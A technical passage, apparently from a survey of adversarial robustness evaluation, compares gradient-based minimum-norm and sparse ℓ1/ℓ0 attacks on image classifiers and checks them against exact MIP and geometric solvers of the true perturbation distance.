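FMN fixes the loss, the optimiser and the schedule of step sizes. In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) tuned all three for each network. They tested combinations of two losses, several optimisers and four schedules on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

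The choice of loss mattered far more than anything else. With the logit margin, average robust accuracy was between 64% and 68%, depending on the optimiser and schedule. With cross-entropy, it was between 83% and 96%. AutoAttack's average for the same networks was 64%, so an evaluator who had picked cross-entropy would have greatly overestimated their robustness. The tuning sample had only 100 images, too few to rank the better combinations, but a gap of at least 15 points between the losses is too large to be due to chance.

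In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the attack around this search. They also changed FMN itself by starting the radius at infinity, so that the attack is unconstrained until its first success, and by dropping the dual-norm estimate. That estimate needs the gradient of the logit margin, which would take an extra backward pass whenever the attack uses another loss. Preliminary tests suggested that the estimate saves queries early on but hardly affects the final result. Under ℓ∞, the attack also steps along the sign of the gradient rather than the gradient itself.

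The search covers three losses: cross-entropy, the logit margin and the difference-of-logits ratio. Plain gradient descent can use either the cosine schedule or one that cuts the step size when an image's loss stops improving. The optimisers Adam and AdaMax adapt the step size themselves. Combining these four ways of updating the perturbation with the three losses gives 12 configurations.

For each configuration, Bayesian optimisation searches for the step size, momentum and other settings that give the smallest median perturbation. The first eight of 32 trials use settings spread over the possible range. A statistical model then predicts the median for untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. Each of the other 24 trials uses the settings with the greatest expected improvement under the model, and its result updates the model.

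Mura and colleagues tuned the attack for nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, 22 of the 27 top-three configurations used the difference-of-logits ratio as the loss. They attribute this to the loss being insensitive to the scale of the logits, which lets one step size suit more networks. Gradient descent with this loss and the cosine schedule was among the top three on every CIFAR-10 network and the best on six. Cross-entropy also did surprisingly well, coming second on one network with a median of 0.05196 against 0.05176 for the winner. Cross-entropy's failure in the earlier study therefore depended on the rest of the attack, but so many parts changed between the two versions that it is hard to tell which was responsible.

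They then measured robust accuracy on 1,000 separate images per network, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged over the nine networks was 68.1% with the original FMN and 65.5% with the configuration that ranked first in tuning. Auto-PGD, run without random starts and with the better of its two losses for each network, gave 65.7%. Tuning therefore removed a 2.7-point overestimate and brought FMN level with Auto-PGD.

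Mura and colleagues say that their attack beat Auto-PGD on seven of the nine networks. This is true if one takes the best of the attack's top three configurations for each network, though on one of the seven the margin was a single image in a thousand. The first-ranked configuration alone won on four networks, tied on one and lost on four. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, it beat Auto-PGD on all three networks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

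The advantage over Auto-PGD is clearer when the goal is a whole robustness curve. On a batch of 128 images, one run of the tuned attack took about 5 seconds and gave a median distance of 0.053. A five-step binary search with Auto-PGD took 18 to 20 seconds and gave 0.054. The difference between the medians is negligible because five halvings of the interval from 0 to 32/255 locate a distance only to within 1/255, or about 0.004.

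These times exclude tuning. The 32 trials for one configuration took 263 seconds, of which the statistical model used only 23. At that rate, tuning all 12 configurations takes about 53 minutes per network, and the best settings differ between networks. Each batch takes around 14 seconds less than with the binary search, so tuning even a single configuration saves time overall only after about 2,500 images.

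### APGDmin: Auto-PGD with a moving radius

Auto-PGD sets its step sizes automatically, which removes most of the tuning, but it needs a fixed radius. Scionis and colleagues combined it with FMN's moving radius in an attack called APGDmin, which supports the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. APGDmin sets its first radius with the dual-norm estimate that HO-FMN had dropped. The radius then shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation when the attack succeeds and expands when it fails, by amounts that decrease on a cosine schedule.

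The moving radius requires two changes to Auto-PGD. The first is to the step size, which Auto-PGD initially sets to twice the radius. If only the radius shrank, the steps would become too long for the ball, so APGDmin scales the step size in proportion to the radius, multiplying it by ε_{t+1}/ε_t at every update.

The other change is at the checkpoints, where Auto-PGD may halve its step size and return to the point with the highest loss. APGDmin instead returns to the best adversarial example it has found. When the radius varies, a larger ball usually contains points with a higher loss, so Auto-PGD's rule would keep returning the search to perturbations that are larger than necessary. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions otherwise keep Auto-PGD's updates, including the momentum.

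Scionis and colleagues ran APGDmin for up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, with either cross-entropy or the difference-of-logits ratio as the loss. In an ensemble limited to 4,000 ℓ∞ queries per image, their selection procedure gave 3,200 to the two versions of APGDmin and the remaining 800 to FMN.

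## Sparse perturbations under the ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms

A PGD step under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes nearly every pixel, whereas the smallest harmful perturbation under ℓ1 or ℓ0 often changes only a few. In the linear example, the best ℓ1 perturbation was (0, −0.125), which changes only the second coordinate. An ℓ1 or ℓ0 attack has to find which coordinates to change as well as how far, so it needs different steps and projections.

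### The steepest ℓ1 step

Under ℓ1 all coordinates share one step budget α, and each unit of it spent on coordinate i raises the loss by about |g_i|. The steepest step therefore spends everything on the coordinate with the largest partial derivative:

$$s_1 = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\,e_j, \qquad j=\arg\max_i |g_i|.$$

Here e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. In the linear example, where the weights are 3 and 4, every step lowers only x₂.

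Changing one coordinate per step is slow on an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, and 100 steps change at most 100 of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, designed the SLIDE attack to change many coordinates at once. It selects the coordinates whose gradient magnitude reaches a chosen percentile, moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, and scales the step to a fixed ℓ1 length. With the 99th percentile, a step changes about 31 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. SLIDE also skips any coordinate already at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it out of range.

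Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that the pixel limits alone are a reason to spread the step across coordinates. If the input in the linear example is (0.5, 0.1), x₂ can fall by only 0.1, so the steepest valid step of size 0.125 lowers x₂ by 0.1 and moves x₁ by the remaining 0.025. In general, the step takes the coordinates in order of gradient magnitude and moves each as far as its limits allow until the total change reaches the step size. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coordinate can move by 0.5 on average, so a step of size ε changes about 2ε coordinates. For ε = 12, a common ℓ1 radius on CIFAR-10, they calculated an average of 24.7 coordinates. The best number varies with the image and the gradient, so they argue against SLIDE's fixed percentile.

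### Soft thresholding

The projection onto the ℓ1 ball takes a point v outside the ball and finds the nearest z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ ε. Charging a price λ for each unit of ℓ1 size splits this into a separate problem for each coordinate:

$$\min_{z_i}\ \tfrac12(z_i-v_i)^2+\lambda|z_i|.$$

For positive z_i the derivative is z_i − v_i + λ, which is zero at z_i = v_i − λ. If v_i is positive but no larger than λ, the minimum is at zero. Negative entries behave the same way with the sign reversed, so

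$$z_i=\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),$$

with λ set so that the absolute values of z add up to ε. This is the soft threshold that PDPGD applies under ℓ1, except that the radius now determines λ.

Projecting v = (0.10, 0.16) onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.125 requires reducing its ℓ1 norm from 0.26 by 0.135. Splitting this reduction equally between the two entries subtracts λ = 0.0675 from each and gives z = (0.0325, 0.0925). Rescaling v, which is correct for ℓ2, would give about (0.048, 0.077). Entries smaller than λ become zero and the others absorb the rest of the reduction, so (0.02, 0.16) projects to (0, 0.125). An algorithm can find λ by sorting the d entries, in time proportional to d log d.

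Repeating the projection can turn dense steps into a sparse perturbation. Suppose an attack on the linear example starts from (0.5, 0.5) and lowers x₁ by 0.10 and x₂ by 0.16. After the projection, the margin is still 0.0325, so the classifier is still correct. Each further gradient step of ℓ2 length 0.1 adds 0.06 to the first reduction and 0.08 to the second. The projection then subtracts the same λ from both, so the gap between them widens by 0.02 with every step. After four such steps, each followed by a projection, x₁ is back at its original value and x₂ is 0.125 lower, which is the exact ℓ1 answer. FMN's ℓ1 version uses the same kind of step and projection but also adjusts the radius.

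### Why clipping afterwards weakens an ℓ1 attack

SLIDE and a later ℓ1 version of PGD projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the pixels to their valid range. Croce and Hein proved that the resulting perturbation never has a larger ℓ1 norm than the one obtained by projecting directly onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel box. Its norm is strictly smaller whenever clipping removes part of the perturbation and the direct projection reaches the ball's full radius.

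Suppose the attack again proposes to lower the two coordinates by 0.10 and 0.16, but x₂ starts at 0.05 and can fall no further than that. Projecting and then clipping gives (0.0325, 0.05), which leaves a third of the radius unused. The exact projection limits each entry to the room r_i that its pixel has:

$$|z_i|=\min\big(\max(|v_i|-\lambda,0),\ r_i\big).$$

With λ = 0.025 this gives (0.075, 0.05), whose ℓ1 norm equals the radius. On the linear classifier, the exact projection lowers the margin by 0.425 and the approximate one by about 0.30.

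If the attack keeps taking gradient steps of length 0.1 and clipping after each projection, the reduction in x₁ approaches but never exceeds 0.055. The perturbation therefore has size at most 0.105, and the attack cannot reach part of the allowed set, however many steps it takes.

The same mismatch exists under ℓ2, but it matters more under ℓ1 because the radius is much larger than the range of a pixel. With a radius of 12 and sparse steps, many pixels reach their limits. In a simulation by Croce and Hein, steps that changed fewer than 50 coordinates left the clipped perturbation far inside the ball, and SLIDE changes about 31 per step. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute. When Croce and Hein compared the projections on two CIFAR-10 networks, the exact one strengthened nearly every attack they tried, including SLIDE.

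Pintor and colleagues also clip after projecting in FMN. This probably does less damage there, because a minimum-norm attack records the perturbation's actual size and can increase its radius after a failure.

### ℓ1-APGD

Croce and Hein built the exact projection into an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD. At first each step changes a fifth of all coordinates. After every 4% of the run, the attack resets this number to two thirds of the number of coordinates changed by the best perturbation so far. If that lowers the number by 5% or less, the step size shrinks by a third, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise the step size returns to its initial value, ε, and the search resumes from the best point. The number of coordinates per step tends to end up near 2ε.

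The full attack spends the first 30% of its steps at a radius of 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. The highest losses usually lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, which a search can take a long time to reach. The same points are inside the larger balls, where they are easier to reach.

They compared the attack with others on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 12. The table gives robust accuracies for four of the classifiers, measured on 1,000 images. The gradient attacks had 100 steps, and Square Attack had 5,000 queries.

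| Classifier | SLIDE | B&B | FAB | ℓ1-APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained with ℓ1-APGD | 66.6% | 62.4% | 67.5% | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| trained for ℓ2 robustness | 32.3% | 35.2% | 37.0% | 27.1% | 50.3% |
| trained for ℓ∞ robustness | 19.7% | 18.7% | 31.1% | 13.1% | 34.5% |
| defence with masked gradients | 33.3% | 72.6% | 78.9% | 41.4% | 20.2% |

ℓ1-APGD gave the lowest accuracy on every classifier except the one with masked gradients. With larger budgets, each of the older attacks still left accuracy more than 10 points too high on at least one classifier. The yardstick was an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, which combines ℓ1-APGD, FAB and Square Attack. One classifier whose developers had reported an ℓ1 accuracy of 59.6% kept 7.6% in this evaluation. Minimum-norm attacks can match the ensemble if they have enough queries: those of Scionis and colleagues equalled or beat it on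 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

Gradient masking can also arise when a network is trained against attacks in one norm and tested in another. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3 discards pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and no ℓ∞ perturbation within the radius can raise them above the threshold. An ℓ1 perturbation can, because it may change a single pixel by much more than 0.3. But the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so a gradient attack cannot detect that raising it would help. The network had high accuracy under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but attacks that use only the classifier's decisions broke it. This probably explains some of the very large ℓ1 distances that FAB and B&B returned for Mądry's MNIST network in Pintor's trial.

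### Counting pixels or colour values

An ℓ0 result depends on what the evaluator counts. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts pixels, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, do the same and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count each colour value separately, which gives 3,072. A limit of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed values, while 11 changed values may lie in as few as four pixels. The two kinds of score are therefore not comparable on colour images, though they agree on MNIST, which is greyscale.

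### Why ℓ0 has no useful gradient

The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero entries of a perturbation, so changing a pixel by 0.2 or by 0.21 adds 1 either way. The count changes only when an entry becomes zero or stops being zero. Its gradient is therefore zero or undefined, and can't be used to choose which entry to remove. The set of perturbations within a given ℓ0 limit is also not convex. For example, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) each change one coordinate, but their midpoint changes two.

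Projecting a perturbation v onto the ℓ0 ball of radius k is easy. Setting an entry v_i to zero adds v_i² to the squared distance, so the nearest perturbation with at most k nonzero entries keeps the k entries largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. For v = (0.10, 0.16) and k = 1, the projection is (0, 0.16). FMN and the ℓ0 version of PGD both use this projection.

The projection hinders the attack by erasing progress on the entries it resets to zero. Suppose k = 1 and every step adds (0.06, 0.08). After the first step, the projection keeps the second entry and resets the first to zero. After the next step, the entries are 0.06 and 0.16, and the projection resets the first to zero again. The second entry's lead grows with each step, so the first can never replace it, even if a large change to the first coordinate would cause an error and a large change to the second would not.

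Zhong and Liu try to avoid this trap by storing the sizes and locations of the changes separately. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, gives every pixel a proposed change, updated with sign steps, and an importance score, updated by gradient ascent. It applies the proposed changes only at the k highest-scoring pixels. One version also updates the proposed changes at unselected pixels, in case their scores rise. If the selection stays the same for three steps without causing a misclassification, the attack draws new random scores.

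The table below gives the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks when an attack may change 20 pixels. Sparse-RS is a random search that needs no gradients, and the Sparse-PGD column reports results for the better of its two versions.

| Training | PGD with ℓ0 projection | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| with ℓ1-APGD | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| with ℓ0 PGD | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% |
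| with Sparse-PGD | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% |

Plain PGD overestimated the robustness of the network trained with ℓ1-APGD by at least 22 points. More worryingly, Sparse-PGD also fails badly in the last two rows. Used alone, it would have overestimated the accuracy of the network trained with Sparse-PGD by 39 points. Zhong and Liu's own ensemble guards against this by running Sparse-RS after the two versions of Sparse-PGD.

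### σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues' attack, σ-zero, is a minimum-norm attack that replaces the count with a smooth function:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma=0.001.$$

Each term is 0 at zero and approaches 1 as the change grows. The slope is what makes the function useful:

| Size of one change | Contribution to the true count | Contribution to the smooth count | Slope |
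|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.47 | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Gradient descent on this function pushes small changes towards zero and hardly touches large ones. The attack minimises

$$\max\big(m(x+\delta),0\big)+\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]+\tfrac1d\,\hat\ell_0(\delta),$$

where the indicator is 1 while the classifier is right. Once the classifier errs, the first two terms are zero and only the smooth count still has a gradient, so the attack starts removing changes. If this makes the classifier right again, the margin term returns. The attack therefore needs no weight between the two goals, unlike C&W.

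After each step, σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the classifier misclassifies the input, which removes more changes, and falls whenever the classifier is correct. The attack divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, and both the step size and the adjustments to τ decrease on a cosine schedule.

Cinà and colleagues gave each attack up to 1,000 steps. The table shows the median number of changed colour values, with seconds per image in brackets.

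| Network | FMN | B&B | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ | 26 (0.6) | 16 (4.7) | 11 (0.7) |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ1 | 52 (0.2) | 34 (5.3) | 32 (0.4) |
| ImageNet, undefended | 12 (0.7) | 7 (232) | 5 (1.2) |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ | 58 (4.3) | 31 (178) | 23 (5.7) |

σ-zero found the smallest perturbations on all four, and B&B came closest but took far longer. Part of FMN's gap may come from its settings, because all the attacks ran with their defaults and FMN's ℓ0 results had depended on tuning in Pintor's trial.

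In tests with a fixed limit on the number of changes, σ-zero again had the highest success rate in most cases. Sparse-PGD did better on a second CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ1 robustness, with 84.6% against 82.7% for σ-zero at a limit of 50 values. Sparse-RS did slightly better on one MNIST network at a limit of 24 values.

Cinà and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time and concluded that all are essential. The results support this for the thresholding. Removing it raised the median on one CIFAR-10 network from 32 changed values to about 3,070, almost the entire image, because the smooth count leaves many tiny changes in place. Removing the gradient scaling raised the median to 65. But keeping τ fixed at 0.3 left the median at 32 and lowered the success rate at 50 values by only 1.4 points. Every variant included the smooth count, so the experiment doesn't measure its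 contribution.

An ℓ1 attack is a poor substitute for an ℓ0 attack. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* points out that SparseFool, which many papers use as a sparse attack, minimises the ℓ1 norm. On the CIFAR-10 network where σ-zero needed a median of 11 changed values, SparseFool's median was 3,072, which is every value in the image.

### Limiting the change to any one coordinate

An ℓ1 radius of 12 lets an attack turn 12 colour values from black to full brightness, or shift all 3,072 by a single brightness level. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) keeps the ℓ1 radius fixed and caps the change to any one coordinate at c. The projection is the soft threshold with limits, as in ℓ1-APGD, except that no r_i can exceed c.

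One study ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN on six standard classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an ℓ1 radius of 4 for the CIFAR sets and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and classifier, it looked for the tightest cap on the change to any one coordinate that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. This cap was 32/255 or less in all 18 pairs, and 2/255 in two of them. At these caps, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success rate. The median size of the largest change fell by 80%, and a measure of how many coordinates share the perturbation nearly tripled.

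The 97% follows largely from the selection rule, which rejects anything below 95%. The caps are more informative. On CIFAR-10, a cap of 16/255 forces an attack to change at least 64 coordinates to use the whole radius, yet ℓ1-APGD's success rate on one network fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. The comparison for SLIDE somewhat favours the capped runs, because they used the exact projection, while the uncapped runs used SLIDE's original one, which Croce and Hein had shown to be weaker.

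When an ℓ1 attack fools a standard network, in many cases a faint perturbation of many coordinates with the same total size fools it too. A high ℓ1 success rate therefore does not show that the network is sensitive to a few large changes. The ℓ1 score measures resistance to a total amount of change, and separate tests are needed to determine how concentrated that change must be.

The caps also exposed failures of the uncapped attacks. On the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack missed errors on at least 15% of the images. More computation reduces such gaps. On another ImageNet network, ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 raised the success rate by 4 points when the attack was run once and by 2 points when the best of five runs was used.

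Enforcing the cap only at the end makes the attacks much less successful. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-APGD and FMN both succeeded on about 92% of images when they applied the cap throughout. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped the finished perturbations, the success rate fell to 46.7% for ℓ1-APGD and 3.8% for FMN. Clipping removes part of the perturbation, and the attack can't then use that part of the radius elsewhere. FMN's rate probably fell further because FMN returns a point just past the decision boundary, where almost any reduction in the perturbation restores the correct class.

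The results for adversarially trained networks were less regular. On the network that Croce and Hein had trained with ℓ1-APGD, that attack kept 97% of its success under a cap of 32/255. For a network trained against several norms at once, the tightest acceptable cap was 64/255. On two networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, ℓ1-APGD fell below 95% of its uncapped success at every cap tested. This is plausible because a tight cap leaves only the kind of perturbations these networks were trained to resist. SLIDE lost nothing at a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet network, but without a cap it had succeeded on only 6% of the images, compared with 21% for ℓ1-APGD, so it had already missed most of the errors that depend on large changes.

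## Checks against the true distance: theory and exact solvers

Comparing two attacks shows how much the weaker one missed, but not how much both missed. Measuring what both missed requires the true minimum distance, which exact methods can compute for some networks. Most of these methods apply to networks built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0) for an input z.

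### Why finding the nearest error is hard

A network of ReLUs can compute any logical formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes

$$1-\max(0,\ c-a-b).$$

This is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 in the other seven cases. A formula with k such clauses needs one more ReLU, which takes the sum of the clauses minus (k − 1). It outputs 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

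Suppose a classifier changes its decision when this last output exceeds ½. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around an input whose coordinates are all 0.5 contains every assignment of true and false. Additional ReLUs can penalise values between 0 and 1 so that fractional inputs don't count as solutions. An attack that always finds an error when one exists would therefore determine whether some assignment makes the formula true. That problem, 3SAT, is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest formulas.

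Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove by reduction from 3SAT that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. They build on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their result covers targeted and untargeted attacks under the ℓp norms, for inputs stored with a fixed number of bits. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, cite a proof that even approximating the distance is hard under ℓ1.

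These are worst-case results. The proofs use networks designed to encode formulas, and trained networks may be much easier to attack. Unless P = NP, no fast attack can be exact on every network. The theorem doesn't estimate how far PGD or FMN results are from the true distance on a particular network.

### Attacking a classifier and securing it

An attacker needs one perturbation that causes an error, while a defender training a network needs parameters for which every allowed perturbation fails. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such parameters is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even when the network has to be robust at only one input. Such a problem may remain hard even for someone who can solve any NP problem instantly. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP, but nobody has proved it.

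Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences. That is plausible, but the theorem is again about the worst case, and developers had tested many of those defences only against weak attacks before publishing them.

They also describe Counter-Attack, a proof-of-concept defence that reverses the attacker's computational advantage. It attacks every input and rejects it if another class lies within a radius ε. If a perturbation no larger than ε turns x into x′, which has a different class, then x is within ε of x′, so an exact attack on x′ will find a change of class and Counter-Attack will reject x′. Fooling this defence with larger perturbations is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running it is only as hard as an attack. If a heuristic attack such as PGD replaces the exact one, every rejection is still justified, but some non-robust inputs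 get through.

### When an estimate has an error bound

For a smooth margin, it is possible to bound the error of the simple estimate m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₂. Let G be the length of the gradient at x, and suppose the gradient changes by at most H per unit of ℓ2 distance. A perturbation of length r can then lower the margin by at most Gr + ½Hr². A perturbation of the same length against the gradient lowers it by at least Gr − ½Hr². Setting the remaining margin to zero in each case gives

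$$\frac{2m}{G+\sqrt{G^2+2Hm}}\ \le\ d_2(x)\ \le\ \frac{2m}{G+\sqrt{G^2-2Hm}},$$

where the upper bound requires 2Hm ≤ G², and the pixel limits are left out. The curved example used for FMN had m = 0.5, G = 5 and H = 20. The estimate is 0.1, the two bounds are 0.085 and 0.138, and the true distance is 0.1136.

The bounds are tight when the margin is small, the gradient is large and the boundary is nearly flat. In 2022, Brau and colleagues developed an error theory for estimates of the ℓ2 distance, which also applies to inputs close to the decision boundary. The bound above does not apply directly to ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite H exists.

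*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) searches a grid of inputs instead of assuming smoothness, though it does assume a known limit on how fast each class's score can change. If the grid is fine enough, the decision at every grid point also holds for all inputs within half a grid step. Every misclassified input then has a misclassified grid point within half a step, so the smallest distance found on the grid exceeds the true distance by at most half a step. But a grid with ten levels for each pixel of an MNIST image has 10⁷⁸⁴ points, so a complete search is infeasible.

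### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

Exact solvers make use of the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input z always lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

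$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le ua,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

When a = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The program also contains the linear layers, the pixel limits and the requirement that some wrong class scores at least as high as the true one. For ℓ∞, it minimises a number ε that is at least as large as the change to any pixel. The ℓ1 objective is also linear, while ℓ2 needs a solver that handles quadratic objectives.

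The solver first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1. This gives an easily solved linear program whose optimum is a lower bound on the distance. The solver then splits the problem by setting one of these variables to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and repeats this within each branch. It can discard any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Once no remaining branch could contain a closer example, that one is the nearest.

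A network with one input and two ReLUs shows what the branches look like. Let x = 0.5 and

$$m(x)=0.2-4\max(0,\ x-0.6)-\max(0,\ 0.4-x).$$

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Values of x | Point where the margin reaches 0 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.4 to 0.6 | none | – |
| on | off | above 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| off | on | below 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| on | on | impossible | – | – |

The minimum distance is 0.15. A gradient attack that starts at 0.5 would not move, because the margin is flat there, but the flatness does not affect the solver.

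Jordan and colleagues compute the same distance geometrically with GeoCert, an algorithm for all ℓp norms with p ≥ 1. It starts in the linear region around the input and keeps a list of the region's faces, ordered by distance from the input. At each step it takes the nearest face. The search ends if this face is on the decision boundary; otherwise, the algorithm adds the faces of the region on the other side. In the example, the first faces are at 0.4 and 0.6, both at distance 0.1, and crossing them reveals the boundary points at 0.65 and 0.2. If the search stops early, the distance to the nearest face on the list is still a proven lower bound on the true distance.

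### Why exact solvers work only on some networks

In the worst case, the running time doubles with every ReLU whose state is undecided. But many ReLUs don't need a variable, because their state cannot change within the radius being tested. With a radius of 0.05 in the example, x stays between 0.45 and 0.55, both ReLUs stay off, and the margin is 0.2 throughout, so no search is needed. To find such ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues start by calculating quick lower and upper limits on each one's input. They solve linear programs for tighter limits only where the quick ones don't determine the state. They also exclude classes that cannot win anywhere within the radius.

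The number of undecided ReLUs depends heavily on how the network was trained:

| Network and ℓ∞ radius | All ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs per image | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for provable robustness, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, same design, trained with PGD, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained for another type of proof, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
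| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for provable robustness, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

The largest network took far less time than the smallest, but it misclassified 73% of the unperturbed test images.

Networks trained in the ordinary way are much harder for exact solvers. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, ran the same solver on an MNIST network with only 200 ReLUs and no robust training. With a limit of one hour per image, they could only establish that the error rate at a radius of 0.05 was between 53% and 94%.

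Simplifying a network after training can help the solver finish in time. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights in the 500-ReLU network to zero. The share of images on which the solver ran out of time fell from 16% to 3%, while the error rate on unperturbed images hardly changed.

### How close attacks come to the exact distance

The first exact comparisons used Reluplex, a solver from Katz and colleagues that determines whether any adversarial example exists within a given radius of an input. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains, the evaluator keeps reducing the radius until the solver proves that no adversarial example remains. The distance to the last one found then exceeds the true minimum by at most the size of the final reduction.

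Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this procedure to check the C&W attack on ten MNIST images. They tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 cases for each combination of network and norm. C&W supplied the first adversarial example and Reluplex searched for a closer one. Reluplex timed out on some cases, so they averaged the completed ones separately. Timeouts can bias exact comparisons generally, because the cases a solver completes may also be the easiest to attack.

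Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison under ℓ∞, with about 2,250 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each data set they trained three small architectures in three ways, giving 18 networks in total, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. For every image they ran PGD, BIM (a similar iterative attack), C&W, DeepFool, the Brendel and Bethge attack, the fast gradient sign method and random noise, and kept the smallest perturbation. They then computed the exact distance with Tjeng's solver. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

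| Comparison with the exact distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the attacks, thorough settings | 4.09% too high | 2.21% too high |
| Mean distance from the attacks, faster settings | 4.65% too high | 2.04% too high |
| Images with a difference below 1/255, thorough settings | 80% | 98% |
| Images left out because the solver found no proven optimum | 12% | 16% |

The faster settings needed only about eight hours on a desktop computer for all the images, so extra computation gained very little here. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained over 99% of the variation in the exact distances, so an evaluator could correct much of the overestimate. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. Removing the sign method and the random noise from the pool barely changed how well it predicted the exact distance.

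This is the best evidence that a varied set of attacks can come very close to the true distance. But it applies to the attacks' combined result, and an evaluator who runs only one attack may do worse. The networks were also weak by current standards. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ones classified only 48–56% of unperturbed images correctly. None of the 18 networks had a defence designed to mislead gradients.

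A small error in distance can still cause a larger error in robust accuracy. An image with a true distance of 0.098 and an estimate 4% too high counts as robust at a radius of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues measured errors of this second type by comparing PGD with their solver on the full MNIST test set. They were able to settle every image for four convolutional networks of the same design, each trained for provable robustness at a different ℓ∞ radius:

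| Radius | Errors without perturbation | Errors under PGD | Exact error rate | Share of vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

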